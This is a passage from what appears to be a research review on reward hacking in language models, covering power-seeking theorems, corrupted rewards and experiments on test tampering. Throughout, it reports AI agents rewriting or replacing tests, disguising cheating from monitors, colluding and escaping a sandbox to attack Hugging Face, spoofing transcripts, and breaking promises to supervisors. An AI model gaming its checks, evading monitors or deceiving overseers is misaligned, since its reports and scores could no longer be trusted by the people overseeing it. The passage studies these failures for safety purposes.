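Thorstad also argues that the count depends on how one divides up the states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to go there. They might really do so, in which case the threat has an easy fix, or they might treat all of Dreamland much like being switched off, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to their behaviour.

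The same construction works on text. If any of ten interchangeable markers could end the empty response, there would be 16 strings instead of seven, and stopping immediately would be best in 10 of 16 cases.

One possible reply is to count only the differences that affect the reward. Dreamland then counts as a single state again, just as the seven strings count as three results when only the last letter matters. I find this convincing as a repair of the theorem, but it requires someone to establish what the reward depends on. The original argument was appealing because it seemed to work without that knowledge.

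Even a repaired theorem would fall well short of catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal realization: power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal pursuit: a wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
- Catastrophic goal pursuit: they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

Money helps with most goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad argues that the theorems at most support the claim that agents will try to keep their options open and continue operating, which is much weaker than the third claim. For a model that produces text, those options are only strings. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when large-scale power-seeking would become plausible.

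Thorstad's remaining objection is that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons against it. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a language model wouldn't misunderstand such an instruction, but much weaker evidence about what a model would do if it controlled a laboratory, because a refusal in a chat is the kind of text that training rewards.

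Turner and Tadepalli speculate that different rewards would train different internal goals into capable agents, which would make the training process itself retargetable. Thorstad answers that this goes well beyond what they have proved. The speculation also depends on the separate question of whether trained models pursue their rewards at all.

### Objectives on outcomes and objectives on actions

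In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) avoid the problem of random rewards by allowing the proxy reward to contain information about the true reward. They ask how much of this information the proxy needs to be safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brought them about. A deontological objective scores the actions themselves, as when a developer trains a model to imitate people.

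The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. The reward depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds, then modifies the simulator so that the code still passes. These changes increase both the reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

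To define catastrophe, they use two baselines, both measured by the true reward:

- The contemporary value is the best expected result of a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward. A robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value is the best expected result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the true one. Such an agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of something arbitrary, so this value can be far lower.

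A result is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold V between these two values. The theorem gives the minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that the proxy must contain for an agent that maximises it to stay above V:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v)

Here v is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that lands heads with probability v. The last quantity, p, measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a highest probability with which a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments, and p is the largest of these averages.

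If V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is about 2.3 bits and the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes, which is hardly prohibitive. The bound becomes very large when v is extremely small, because D grows with the number of bits needed to single out a safe outcome. Marklund and colleagues suggest that singling one out could take terabytes when an outcome is a complete record of future observations. Any particular outcome is probably unattainable, so a safe proxy would also need to identify millions or billions of alternatives.

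The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad reveals nothing about a nearly identical blackout. A second version groups outcomes that have the same reward and assumes independence only between groups. Here p is the chance of reaching any outcome in a group. Marklund and colleagues argue that p can still be tiny, but they assume that all the outcomes in a group are equally attainable. I doubt this for broad groups, because a capable agent could nearly always find some way to keep the grid running, which would make p close to 1 and reduce the bound to D.

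They also prove that limiting an agent's capability can help. However little information the proxy contains, some combination of proxy and KL penalty strength beats the contemporary value, provided that the best uninformed policies are not always equally good in practice. Like Skalse and colleagues' result on finite sets of policies, this guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, not that the developer has it.

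### Where a maths check, a unit test and a rubric fall

The name "verifiable outcome reward" is misleading here because the outcome is the final answer, which the model writes itself. A maths check therefore scores an action. Whether each of the other rewards scores an action or an outcome depends on what can change the score.

| Reward | What determines the score | Type of objective |
|---|---|---|
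| Maths check | The final answer in the response | On actions |
| Unit tests on a submitted program that cannot affect the tests | The text of the program | On actions |
| Unit tests after an agent has worked on a project | The state of the files, possibly including the tests | On outcomes |
| Rubric for a written response | The response, as the judge reads it | On actions |
| Rubric for later events, such as a patient's recovery | Those events | On outcomes |

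A rubric for a written response may include a question about consequences, such as whether the advice would help the patient. The judge sees only the text, so a response can earn credit by sounding helpful, but not by changing what happens to the patient.

One could make a maths check fit the theorem by treating the response itself as the outcome, but the theorem would then have no content. The model can produce any string, so p is 1 for a single prompt, and the model has no environment to exploit. Choosing a policy blindly is then equivalent to maximising an unrelated reward, since both produce a string chosen without regard to the true reward. The two baselines are therefore equal, which leaves no gap in which to place a threshold.

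Marklund and colleagues claim that their results apply to any objective from modern industrial AI development, but this is too strong for rewards on single responses. Such rewards can still be hacked, but pursuing a high score on them does not lead to a damaged energy grid. Marklund and colleagues also leave open what their theorem implies for models that developers train and then deploy without further updates.

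### The compliance gap

Users often care about what an agent does as well as what it writes. In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) studied agents told to follow a particular procedure, such as opening 50 files one at a time. In all ten sessions with the default wording, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to read the files individually and then read them in a batch. None of the six models tested followed the procedure in any of the 60 default sessions. Shin defines the compliance gap as the rate at which a model agrees to a procedure minus the rate at which it follows it.

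Shin's first theorem is supposed to show that training makes this gap inevitable. It assumes that the reward R depends only on the text y, that the user's benefit U depends on the behaviour b, and that b varies under a policy that maximises R. It concludes that another policy earns the same reward and benefits the user more.

The assumptions nearly contain this conclusion. Suppose a policy reads the files one at a time in half of its sessions and in a batch in the other half, but writes the same report and gets the same reward either way. A policy that always reads them one at a time would earn the same reward and serve the user better. The argument also requires that the policy can control the variation and that the variation matters to the user. If b varies only because the computer returns the files in a random order, there may be no better policy.

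Shin then infers that the average compliance gap is positive, but this doesn't follow from the first conclusion. The policy that always reads the files individually is also optimal for the reward, and its gap is zero. The theorem shows that an honest and a dishonest policy can earn the same reward, which is possible even when the reward is unhackable, but it doesn't show that the dishonest policy earns more.

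A preference could come from a penalty that the theorem leaves out. Suppose training multiplies the reward by 0.999 for every token, and each tool call takes 100 tokens. Opening 50 files separately would then reduce a reward of 1 to about 0.007, while a single batch call would reduce it to about 0.90. Shin mentions a related result from economics, in which workers with several tasks concentrate on the ones their employer can measure. That explanation seems more promising than the theorem, but testing it would require knowing how these models were rewarded, which the experiments did not measure.

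The experiments also fit poorly with inevitability. When the prompt forbade batch reading, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied in every session, although GPT-4o still never did. Removing the batch tools raised average compliance from 0% to 74.7%, and a single correction during the session worked in all 30 cases. Compliance also varied by task, averaging 97% for recording the reasons behind decisions but 4% for masking private data before analysing it, a task that offered no batch tool. Shin attributes this pattern to training that rewards detailed explanations and ignores the order of steps.

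A second theorem is that no reader of the text can recover the part of the behaviour that the text does not predict. This is true almost by definition, and it doesn't determine how large that part is. If 30% of the sessions ending with a certain message were compliant, a reader of that message can classify at most 70% of them correctly. A reader could classify every session correctly if compliant sessions always ended with a recognisably different message.

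In Shin's test, the majority verdict of nine human raters identified none of 15 compliant sessions. Language models that read the same text classified 40% to 53% of all sessions correctly on average, and the best reached 60%. Random guessing among the three categories would give about 33%. The text therefore contained some information about the behaviour, but not enough to rely on.

Both theorems depend on a narrow meaning of "text" that excludes tool calls. But the model also writes its tool calls, so a verifier that reads the whole transcript, not only the final message, can count the files the agent opened. The reward would then depend on that behaviour, and the first theorem's main assumption would fail.

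## Agents whose outputs change what the verifier reads

A coding agent runs commands before anything grades it, and the grader then reads what those commands left behind, such as files, logs or a database. If the agent could have altered any of these, its reward depends on the state of an environment, as the cleaning robot's does. An answer checker's reward is V(x, y), and nothing the model writes can change V. For the agent, it is closer to

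reward = result of running the tests in s on the program in s

where s is the state of the project at the end of the episode.

If the leap-year tests are read-only, a program passes only if it classifies 2023, 2024 and 2000 correctly. A coding agent with write access to the tests can make any program pass, even an empty one. Reward tampering means changing the process that computes the reward instead of doing the task.

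The hackability theorem holds for any environment, so it covers this case. But a policy can find an error to exploit more easily here, because one kind of edit to the test file works on every task.

### One coding episode

Suppose the agent has to repair the leap-year function inside a larger project. At each stage, it can get the reward without making the repair, unless the developer has prevented this.

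| Stage | What the reward depends on | Way to the reward without the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the task | The file that states the problem | Replace it with an easier problem |
| Explores the project | Any stored answer or reference solution | Copy it or call it |
| Writes the function | The function's code | Add special cases for the tested years |
| Runs the tests | The test files | Weaken or replace them |
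| Submits the work | The grader, which executes the agent's code | Have that code interfere with the grader |
| Waits for the score | The log or result file that the grader reads | Write a passing result into it |

Copying a stored solution or adding special cases leaves the grading process intact, so neither is tampering. Special cases work even against tests that nobody can alter. *Kevin* (2025) encountered copying while training models to write fast GPU code. A 7-billion-parameter model often called the reference implementation instead of writing its own. The developers switched to a stronger model and gave a reward of 0 to any response that used the reference library's functions.

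### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model this situation by adding one element to an MDP, a corruption function C. In state s, the agent observes

observed reward(s) = C_s( true reward(s) )

In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, C turns every true reward into 1, and elsewhere it leaves the reward unchanged. The same elements apply to a test harness, the program that runs the tests and reports the result.

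| Element | Test harness |
|---|---|
| State | The project's files when the grader runs |
| True reward | Whether the program does its job |
| Observed reward | Pass or fail |
| Corruption function | Turns any true reward into a pass once the agent has replaced the tests |
| Safe state | A grader with its own copy of the tests, which the agent cannot write to |

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent by its regret, the true reward it loses compared with an agent that knows the environment. They prove that if the true reward and the corruption function could be anything, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

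The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. Suppose an agent ends each of 100 episodes by either repairing the code or replacing the tests, and passes either way. In one world the designer wants repaired code, and the pass from replaced tests is corrupt. In the mirror world the designer wants replaced tests, so the pass from repaired code is the corrupt one. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. If it repairs the code in 70 episodes, it loses 30 in the first world and 70 in the second. No policy can keep both losses below 50, and the worst policy loses 100 in one of the worlds.

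The rewards alone do not rule out the mirror world, though it is absurd to anyone who knows what test files are for. Moya and colleagues' three developers, who have identical training records, face the same problem.

Even when few states are corrupt, an agent that maximises observed reward can get almost no true reward. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with at most two corrupt states where this happens. When 100 states might be corrupt, the agent in these environments loses 99% of the reward available at each step. An agent that tries to infer the true reward and maximise that instead can do just as badly, because it cannot tell whether the state it estimates to be best is corrupt.

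### The information that escapes the result

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt state's high reward is wrong. Everitt and colleagues call the alternative decoupled feedback, in which the agent can learn the reward of one state while in another. For example, a robot in the kitchen could ask someone there whether showering is a good use of its time.

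If at most q states are corrupt, they prove that an agent can learn the whole true reward function when, for every state, at least one of these holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state.
- It can observe the state's reward from more than 2q states.

In the second case a majority vote is always right, because at most q of the observations are wrong. With one corrupt state, three observers are enough. The theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other.

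For a test harness, the safe state is the practical option. The grader copies the program out of the agent's workspace and runs it against tests stored elsewhere. A vote among graders helps only if the agent cannot corrupt most of them at once, and three copies of the tests in one writable folder count as one observer. The agent in the theorem works out the true reward itself, whereas GRPO uses whatever reward the grader returns, so in RLVR the developer has to build the safe observation into the grader.

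This remedy works against tampering but not against tests that omit cases. The theorem assumes that an observation is wrong because of where the agent makes it, as with the short-circuited sensor, but a test suite with no test for 1900 lacks that test wherever it runs.

Everitt and colleagues also analyse an agent that gets no extra information but optimises less hard. It picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, a method called quantilisation. If a fraction f of states is corrupt, its regret per step is at most

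1 − (1 − √f)²

which is about 0.06 when f is 0.1%. The guarantee assumes that high true reward is common, with at least half of the possibly corrupt states worth 1/2 or more. Hard programming tasks are the opposite, since almost every state of the files contains a program that fails. If a model repairs the code in one episode out of 1,000 and replaces the tests in ten, a random choice among the passing episodes is a tampered one about 91% of the time.

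### What happens when honest success is rare

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested how training changes when honest success is rare. They trained two small models on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a collection of interview exercises. A response received a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if the code passed every test. In one condition, the model could also rewrite the function that ran the tests, although no prompt suggested doing so.

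With write access, both models went through the same three phases in all five runs:

1. For about ten steps, many responses rewrote the tests, but the new tests still made real checks that the model's own solution failed.
2. For the next fifteen or so, the models mostly tried to solve the problems and rarely succeeded.
3. They then returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with statements that only printed a message, and this took over.

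The table compares models trained with and without write access. For every model, Wu and Tang measured the hack rate on new problems with the tests writable and accuracy on the same problems with the tests locked.

| Model | Write access in training | Hack rate | Accuracy with locked tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | No | 2.5% | 15.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | Yes | 99.9% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | No | 1.9% | 6.8% |
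| Llama-3.2-3B | Yes | 78.9% | 1.9% |

The two conditions differ only in what the grader let the model change, so this is good evidence that the exposed reward caused the tampering. Phi-4-mini's accuracy on HumanEval fell much less, from 68.2% to 57.3%, which suggests the model had mostly stopped attempting problems like those in training, rather than lost the ability to program.

GRPO's formula gives a hack a larger advantage when honest solutions are scarce. Wu and Tang sampled 16 responses per problem. If all of them compile and the only one that passes has replaced the tests, its advantage is +3.87. If four honest solutions also pass, all five responses get +1.48. *Kevin* gives the same explanation for the hacks in its own training, which were often the only responses with a positive reward. Two of Wu and Tang's experiments support this explanation. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept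 producing honest solutions and never returned to tampering, though Llama still did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct responses could contribute to each update, tampering took over sooner.

The paper describes its setup as a stress test and points out that restricting an agent's permissions is usually simpler than its proposed remedy, which reduces the reward of responses whose internal activations resemble those for sentences about taking shortcuts. The remedy lowered Phi-4-mini's hack rate to 24.9% and raised its accuracy with locked tests to 12.0%. With a language-model judge that penalised apparent hacking, the hack rate was 31.6% and the accuracy was 8.1%.

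### Learning to tamper from examples

In *Countdown-Code*, the cheating examples got through an ordinary filtering step. Khalifa and colleagues filtered o4-mini's solutions by the proxy reward, keeping every one that passed the tests, including some where o4-mini had replaced the check when it could not solve the problem. When they filtered by the true reward instead, cheating stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78, the highest of any condition.

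The examples may also have determined how the model cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had trained on them, almost always replaced the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, left the test intact and changed the target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, so this comparison is only weak evidence that the examples made the difference.

*Right in the Right Way* (2026) used the same environment with demonstrations, 10% of which contained cheating. Training on the proxy reward alone quickly led to exploitation. Adding a learned reward for resembling the demonstrations kept cheating minimal and brought accuracy close to that of training on the true reward.

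Tampering is easier to detect than a wrong program that passes, because it changes a file that should have stayed the same. In *Countdown-Code*, comparing the files before and after is enough to find every cheat. Khalifa and colleagues used this comparison to reduce the reward for cheating from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.75. All of these penalties brought cheating below 20% while the true reward kept improving. A strict instruction not to touch the tests also suppressed cheating, but the true reward fell to zero.

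A partial penalty does not always discourage cheating, however, because GRPO rescales rewards. Suppose the penalty cuts a cheating response's reward from 1 to 0.25. In a group of eight with one honest success, the cheating response's advantage falls from +1.73 to about +0.28. If it is the only response with any reward, its advantage is +2.65 with or without the penalty. On problems the model never solves honestly, the penalty therefore removes the incentive to cheat only if it reduces the reward to 0.

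The trained models also cheated more on HumanEval, where they could see a few of the tests but not the rest. GPT-5-nano judged which of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats, for example because they returned values copied from those tests. The share judged to be cheats rose from 3% before training to 38% afterwards for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 4% to 41% for a version specialised in code. GPT-5-nano's agreement with human labels was only moderate to substantial, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is large. Copying a test's values is a different action from replacing the test, so the models carried over something broader than one particular edit.

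### Safety gridworlds in text

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapts a 2017 suite of small grid environments for language models. Each environment that tests for a flawed reward has an observed reward and a hidden reward that measures what the designer wants. In the tampering environment, the agent should water tomatoes, but it can also use a bucket that makes every tomato look watered. The table gives average scores for models not trained on the task.

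| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The gaps are consistent with models using the bucket, but the prompt didn't state the goal or what earned reward, so a model could have used the bucket without knowing that this was wrong. Apparent good behaviour in the suite is just as hard to interpret. In another environment, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well because it didn't avoid an off switch, but its reasoning shows that it mistook the switch for an item to collect.

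Çağatan and Zhao ran reinforcement learning on four environments, not including the tomato environment. In one, a boat is supposed to complete laps, which the hidden reward measures, but the observed reward is for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. Before training, the four Qwen2.5 models scored near the bottom on both rewards. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters moved back and forth over one tile, earning an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Neither prompts that encouraged exploration nor finer credit for individual steps prevented similar failures in the environments where the researchers tried them.

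The boat does not change how its reward is computed, so this is reward hacking without tampering. Its behavior isn't the best policy for the observed reward either, since completing laps would earn about 50. The models settled on the first behavior that earned reward and never tried a full lap. A theorem about optimal policies would therefore predict completed laps here rather than this failure.

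### When hacking spreads to other behaviour

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. According to Khalifa and colleagues' summary, Claude models that had learned to hack coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated settings by pretending to share their developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging code for safety research.

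MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced this spread by training the model with an instruction that presented hacking as acceptable. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) gives examples of such instructions. One is to hack whenever possible because this will help test the environments, with the added statement that "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." At the other extreme is an instruction stating that only dangerously misaligned AIs would use such hacks.

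A plausible explanation is that a model that hacks on request is still following instructions, whereas a model that hacks against its developer's evident wishes is practising behaviour that generalises badly. Whatever the reason, the instruction does not change the reward function or the harness, so two runs with the same rewards can produce models that behave differently elsewhere, even if both hack equally often. A theorem about the reward function alone cannot predict that difference.

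When Khalifa and colleagues tried this method, called inoculation prompting, cheating nearly disappeared once they removed the instruction, but the true reward dropped early in training and only partly recovered. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can leave wider misbehaviour hidden until something in the context triggers it, so a model that behaves well in ordinary tests may still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

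### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating and published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. According to a summary by the company noze, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation sent each other over 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

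SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that much of the board's activity concerned "impossible" challenges in the ExploitGym evaluation, which the agents tried to pass by tricking the automated scorer. METR concluded that the attack grew out of this work and seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys.

This is the situation Everitt and colleagues modeled, at a larger scale than in any sandboxed experiment. The score depended on a system outside the text, some tasks could not be solved honestly, and the agents looked for other ways to get the score. It also shows that developers cannot assume an agent can reach only the files they meant it to reach.

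The incident is much weaker evidence about which training rewards, if any, produced this behaviour. It happened during an evaluation, and evaluation scores do not normally update the model, so GRPO was not reinforcing the attack at the time. The behaviour could have come from earlier rewards for passing checks, the evaluation's instructions, or messages that agents read on the board. The agents also influenced one another, so the 700 participants provide far fewer than 700 independent observations.

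Redwood Research notes that nearly all the data came from 7 to 13 July. At the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI dated the first use of such boards during training to May, and said that its own infrastructure was still compromised after 13 July. If coordination on those boards raised rewards, training may have reinforced it, but the investigation's agreed scope excluded this question.

Conclusions about motive also depend on records that the agents could influence. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An investigator who relies on such transcripts has the same problem as the robot in the shower, and needs logs stored where the agents could not write. Even with perfect logs, attributing the behaviour to training would require comparing copies of the same model trained with and without a grader they could alter, as Wu and Tang did.

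## From optimal policies to trained models

The statement that a reward "creates an incentive" to tamper with tests can mean three different things.

| Claim | Meaning | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | The policy with the highest expected reward tampers | The reward function and the environment |
| Training | Training makes tampering more likely | Also the starting policy and the optimiser |
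| Motive | The trained model tampers because it expects the grader to reward this | The computation inside the model |

A theorem about reward functions compares the scores of policies, so it can support the optimality claim but not the other two. Training can produce a policy that is not optimal. For example, the boat moved back and forth over one tile even though laps would have earned more reward, because the models never tried those laps and training could not reinforce them.

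Suppose replacing the tests always earns full reward, and the starting policy does it once in 10,000 responses. If that rate holds, a run of 1,000 groups of eight has about a 55% chance of including a response that replaces the tests. At a rate of one in a million, the chance is 0.8%. The optimality claim is true in both cases. The gradient results of Moya and colleagues and of Li and colleagues are relevant to the training claim because they take the starting policy and the update rule into account.

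None of these results supports the motive claim. A model might replace the tests out of habit, because it takes passing the tests to be the whole task, or because it wants the grader's approval, and the same response would receive the same reward in each case.

### Reward as reinforcement

Alex Turner, who led the work on the power-seeking theorems, has argued since 2022 that training on a reward does not generally produce a model that pursues reward. In his account, a reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's computations just before each press mostly concern rubbish, such as recognising a can and reaching for it, so the button strengthens those. The robot may later learn what the button does, but if it cares about clearing rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, since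 doing so would make it care about the button instead.

Turner argues that models need not come to want reward just because training selects for high reward, since it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object, training also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce animals that aim for it. Turner also rejects the appeal to convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms find the optimal policy, because their conditions require far more exploration than a real agent could survive.

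Turner allowed that if an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, a reward will strengthen those thoughts. This exception matters more for language models than he realised in 2022. He had argued that an agent early in training would not yet have learned about reward, so training would give it other goals first. He no longer endorses that argument, because a pretrained model has learned about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins.

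He now considers reward-seeking more likely for two further reasons. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward and applied it to themselves. It also seems easy to deliberately make a language model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

### Gaming the task or pursuing the signal

In December 2025, Turner responded to people who thought the reward hacking of current models refuted his argument. He distinguishes specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, from reward optimisation, in which it tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake. Writing a function that returns stored answers for the inputs 2023, 2024 and 2000 is specification gaming. Overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the maximum is reward optimisation if the model does it for the sake of the reward itself. He thinks essentially all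 the hacking observed so far is specification gaming.

Turner's main evidence is a 2024 study in which Anthropic tested whether models that had learned milder forms of gaming would go on to alter their own reward. In one example, a model changed the code to return a perfect score of 100 and did not tell the user. Turner puts the frequency at 8 in 33,000 trials.

The models that Wu and Tang trained rewrote the tests far more often, but training had rewarded that edit, so it could be a learned habit. The two categories are also hard to tell apart. In a discussion of Turner's defence, one commenter mentioned a model that was supposed to speed up a function and overwrote the timer to show zero. Another classed the timer as an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than as part of it.

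Turner predicts that reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser, and he has stated what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to show a model that

- chooses reward without completing the task over completing it without reward, more than 70% of the time across diverse tasks
- learned this from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions or demonstrations
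- tries to influence the reward signal itself

He also makes a second, stricter prediction about whether such behaviour comes from training alone. To refute it, the behaviour would also have to appear in a model that had never read about AI, persist after stereotypes about misbehaving AI were removed, or be traced by credible analysis to reinforcement learning alone. Wu and Tang's runs do not meet even the conditions for refuting his first prediction. They covered only one kind of task, and an honest solution would also have earned the reward, so the model never had to choose between solving the task honestly and earning the reward.

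Some commenters accept the distinction but think it omits an important case. They describe OpenAI's reasoning model o3 as wanting to "solve the task". In their description, the task is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intends, so tampering with test code counts as solving it. Such a model would invent methods that training never rewarded, though it might not pursue the reward signal itself. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) supports part of this description. The models it discusses showed awareness that users did not want them to cheat, and they disavowed the cheating when asked.

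### Fitness-seeking

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward as only one of several goals that training could favour for the same reasons. A fitness-seeker is a model that pursues whatever causes training to keep its behaviour, or something close to it. Three idealised types illustrate the range:

- A reward-on-the-episode seeker wants high reward on the current episode.
- A return-on-the-action seeker wants strong reinforcement of its current action only.
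- A deployment-influence seeker wants developers to select and deploy it, even at the cost of reward now.

A schemer, by contrast, wants influence after deployment to achieve a further goal. A model that has only learned to store test answers is neither, because its behaviour has no such general aim.

The first two types are often indistinguishable under RLVR. They behave alike when the only reward arrives at the end and is not discounted, because every action then has the same return as the whole episode. They behave differently when developers reward separate actions differently.

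Redwood Research considers these goals plausible because they are simple, apply in every training environment, and can be pursued directly, without a long-term plan. Turner had already considered a version of this argument, in which every task in a wide range could strengthen reasoning about reward, while each task-specific skill is reinforced only by its own task. But he pointed out that training selects just as strongly for doing the rewarded activities, so a wide range of tasks isn't enough to settle which goals a model learns. The range of tasks does suggest that his rubbish robot, which has a single task, is a poor model of a training run with thousands of kinds of checked problems.

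The types also differ in how easily a developer would notice them. Redwood Research proposes an "honest test", which truthfully offers the model full control of its own training inside an isolated container. A model that seeks only current reward should set that reward to the maximum, while one that seeks deployment should decline because accepting might keep it from being deployed. Training against the models that fail the test could therefore leave a developer with models that are harder to detect.

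Redwood Research's later piece *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers still warrant substantial concern but are in many ways safer than schemers, partly because separate instances generally don't share a goal.

### Rewards that see only behaviour

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argues that "behaviourist" rewards, which depend only on outward behaviour or the state of the world, will eventually produce models that conceal misconduct. This large class includes answer checkers, unit tests and rubric judges. Such a reward penalises lying only when the grader detects it, so it reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules".

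Suppose an honest attempt passes half the time. A model can also edit the tests openly, which a monitor catches 90% of the time, or in disguise, which it catches 20% of the time. If an honest pass or an uncaught edit earns 1 and anything else earns 0, the expected reward is 0.5 for honesty, 0.1 for open cheating and 0.8 for disguised cheating. Disguised cheating is therefore the optimal policy of the three. Byrnes also needs a claim about motive, because he predicts that the model will come to value undetected misconduct and look for it in new situations.

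He does not think traps solve the problem, because a prisoner punished for several failed escapes learns which escapes fail but does not learn to prefer prison. One commenter objected that oversight only needs to be good enough that the model cannot systematically exploit it.

Byrnes aims his argument mainly at a future AI that learns as the brain does. He extends it to language models whose competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning, but he doesn't think current models fit that description yet. He notes that RLVR-trained models have often lied and cheated. But as far as he knows, each training episode runs in a sandbox and has no real-world effects before the reward arrives, which he thinks limits the damage. He thinks developers may give up that protection, and he expects more RLVR to dilute the good behaviour that comes from pretraining. The Hugging Face incident suggests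 that sandboxes can also fail, though it happened during an evaluation rather than training.

The same commenter pointed out that every reward covers actions over a limited period, so secretly gaining power helps only if it brings reward within that period, which is currently short. Byrnes answered that an agent can plan beyond the period its past rewards covered, as his ten-year-old does with a thirty-year career plan, but he was discussing brain-like AI and set RLVR aside. The commenter agreed that training on short episodes might accidentally produce long-term desires, but concluded that Byrnes had shown only that this was possible, not that it was likely.

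The objection is strongest when a model gives a single response to an answer checker, because nothing after the final answer can affect the score. It is weaker for agents that work for days before anyone grades them. Redwood Research adds that the incentive to seek power depends on how long the model believes its episode to be. A model that regards its entire deployment as one episode has much more to gain from power.

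### Changing what a model believes about its grader

These views predict the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the user wants. An experiment can distinguish them by making the model believe that the grader rewards something other than what the user or developer wants. A model that pursues the grader's approval should then change its behaviour, while a model acting from habit should behave as before and one that serves the user should keep doing so.

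Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They fine-tuned models on thousands of synthetic articles, memos and transcripts that described the grader's preference as fact. They kept the preference out of the prompt because capable models may suspect a test if they see it there.

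In an early version, the documents described only one party's preference. Models then often inferred that other parties wanted the same thing, so the result was ambiguous. The final version sets the grader against an opposing party, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a feature and the other party its opposite, while a second copy learns the reverse. The measure is

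grader gap = rate of the feature when the grader prefers it − rate when the opposing party prefers it

The researchers applied this to four checkpoints from o3's reinforcement learning on capabilities, before any safety training. They used harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, on 14 coding evaluations. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to authority. But the growth was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

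The next experiment tested honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then had to either break the promise or fail the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

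In both columns, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The late checkpoint broke the promise at close to the 87% rate even before it learned either belief. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

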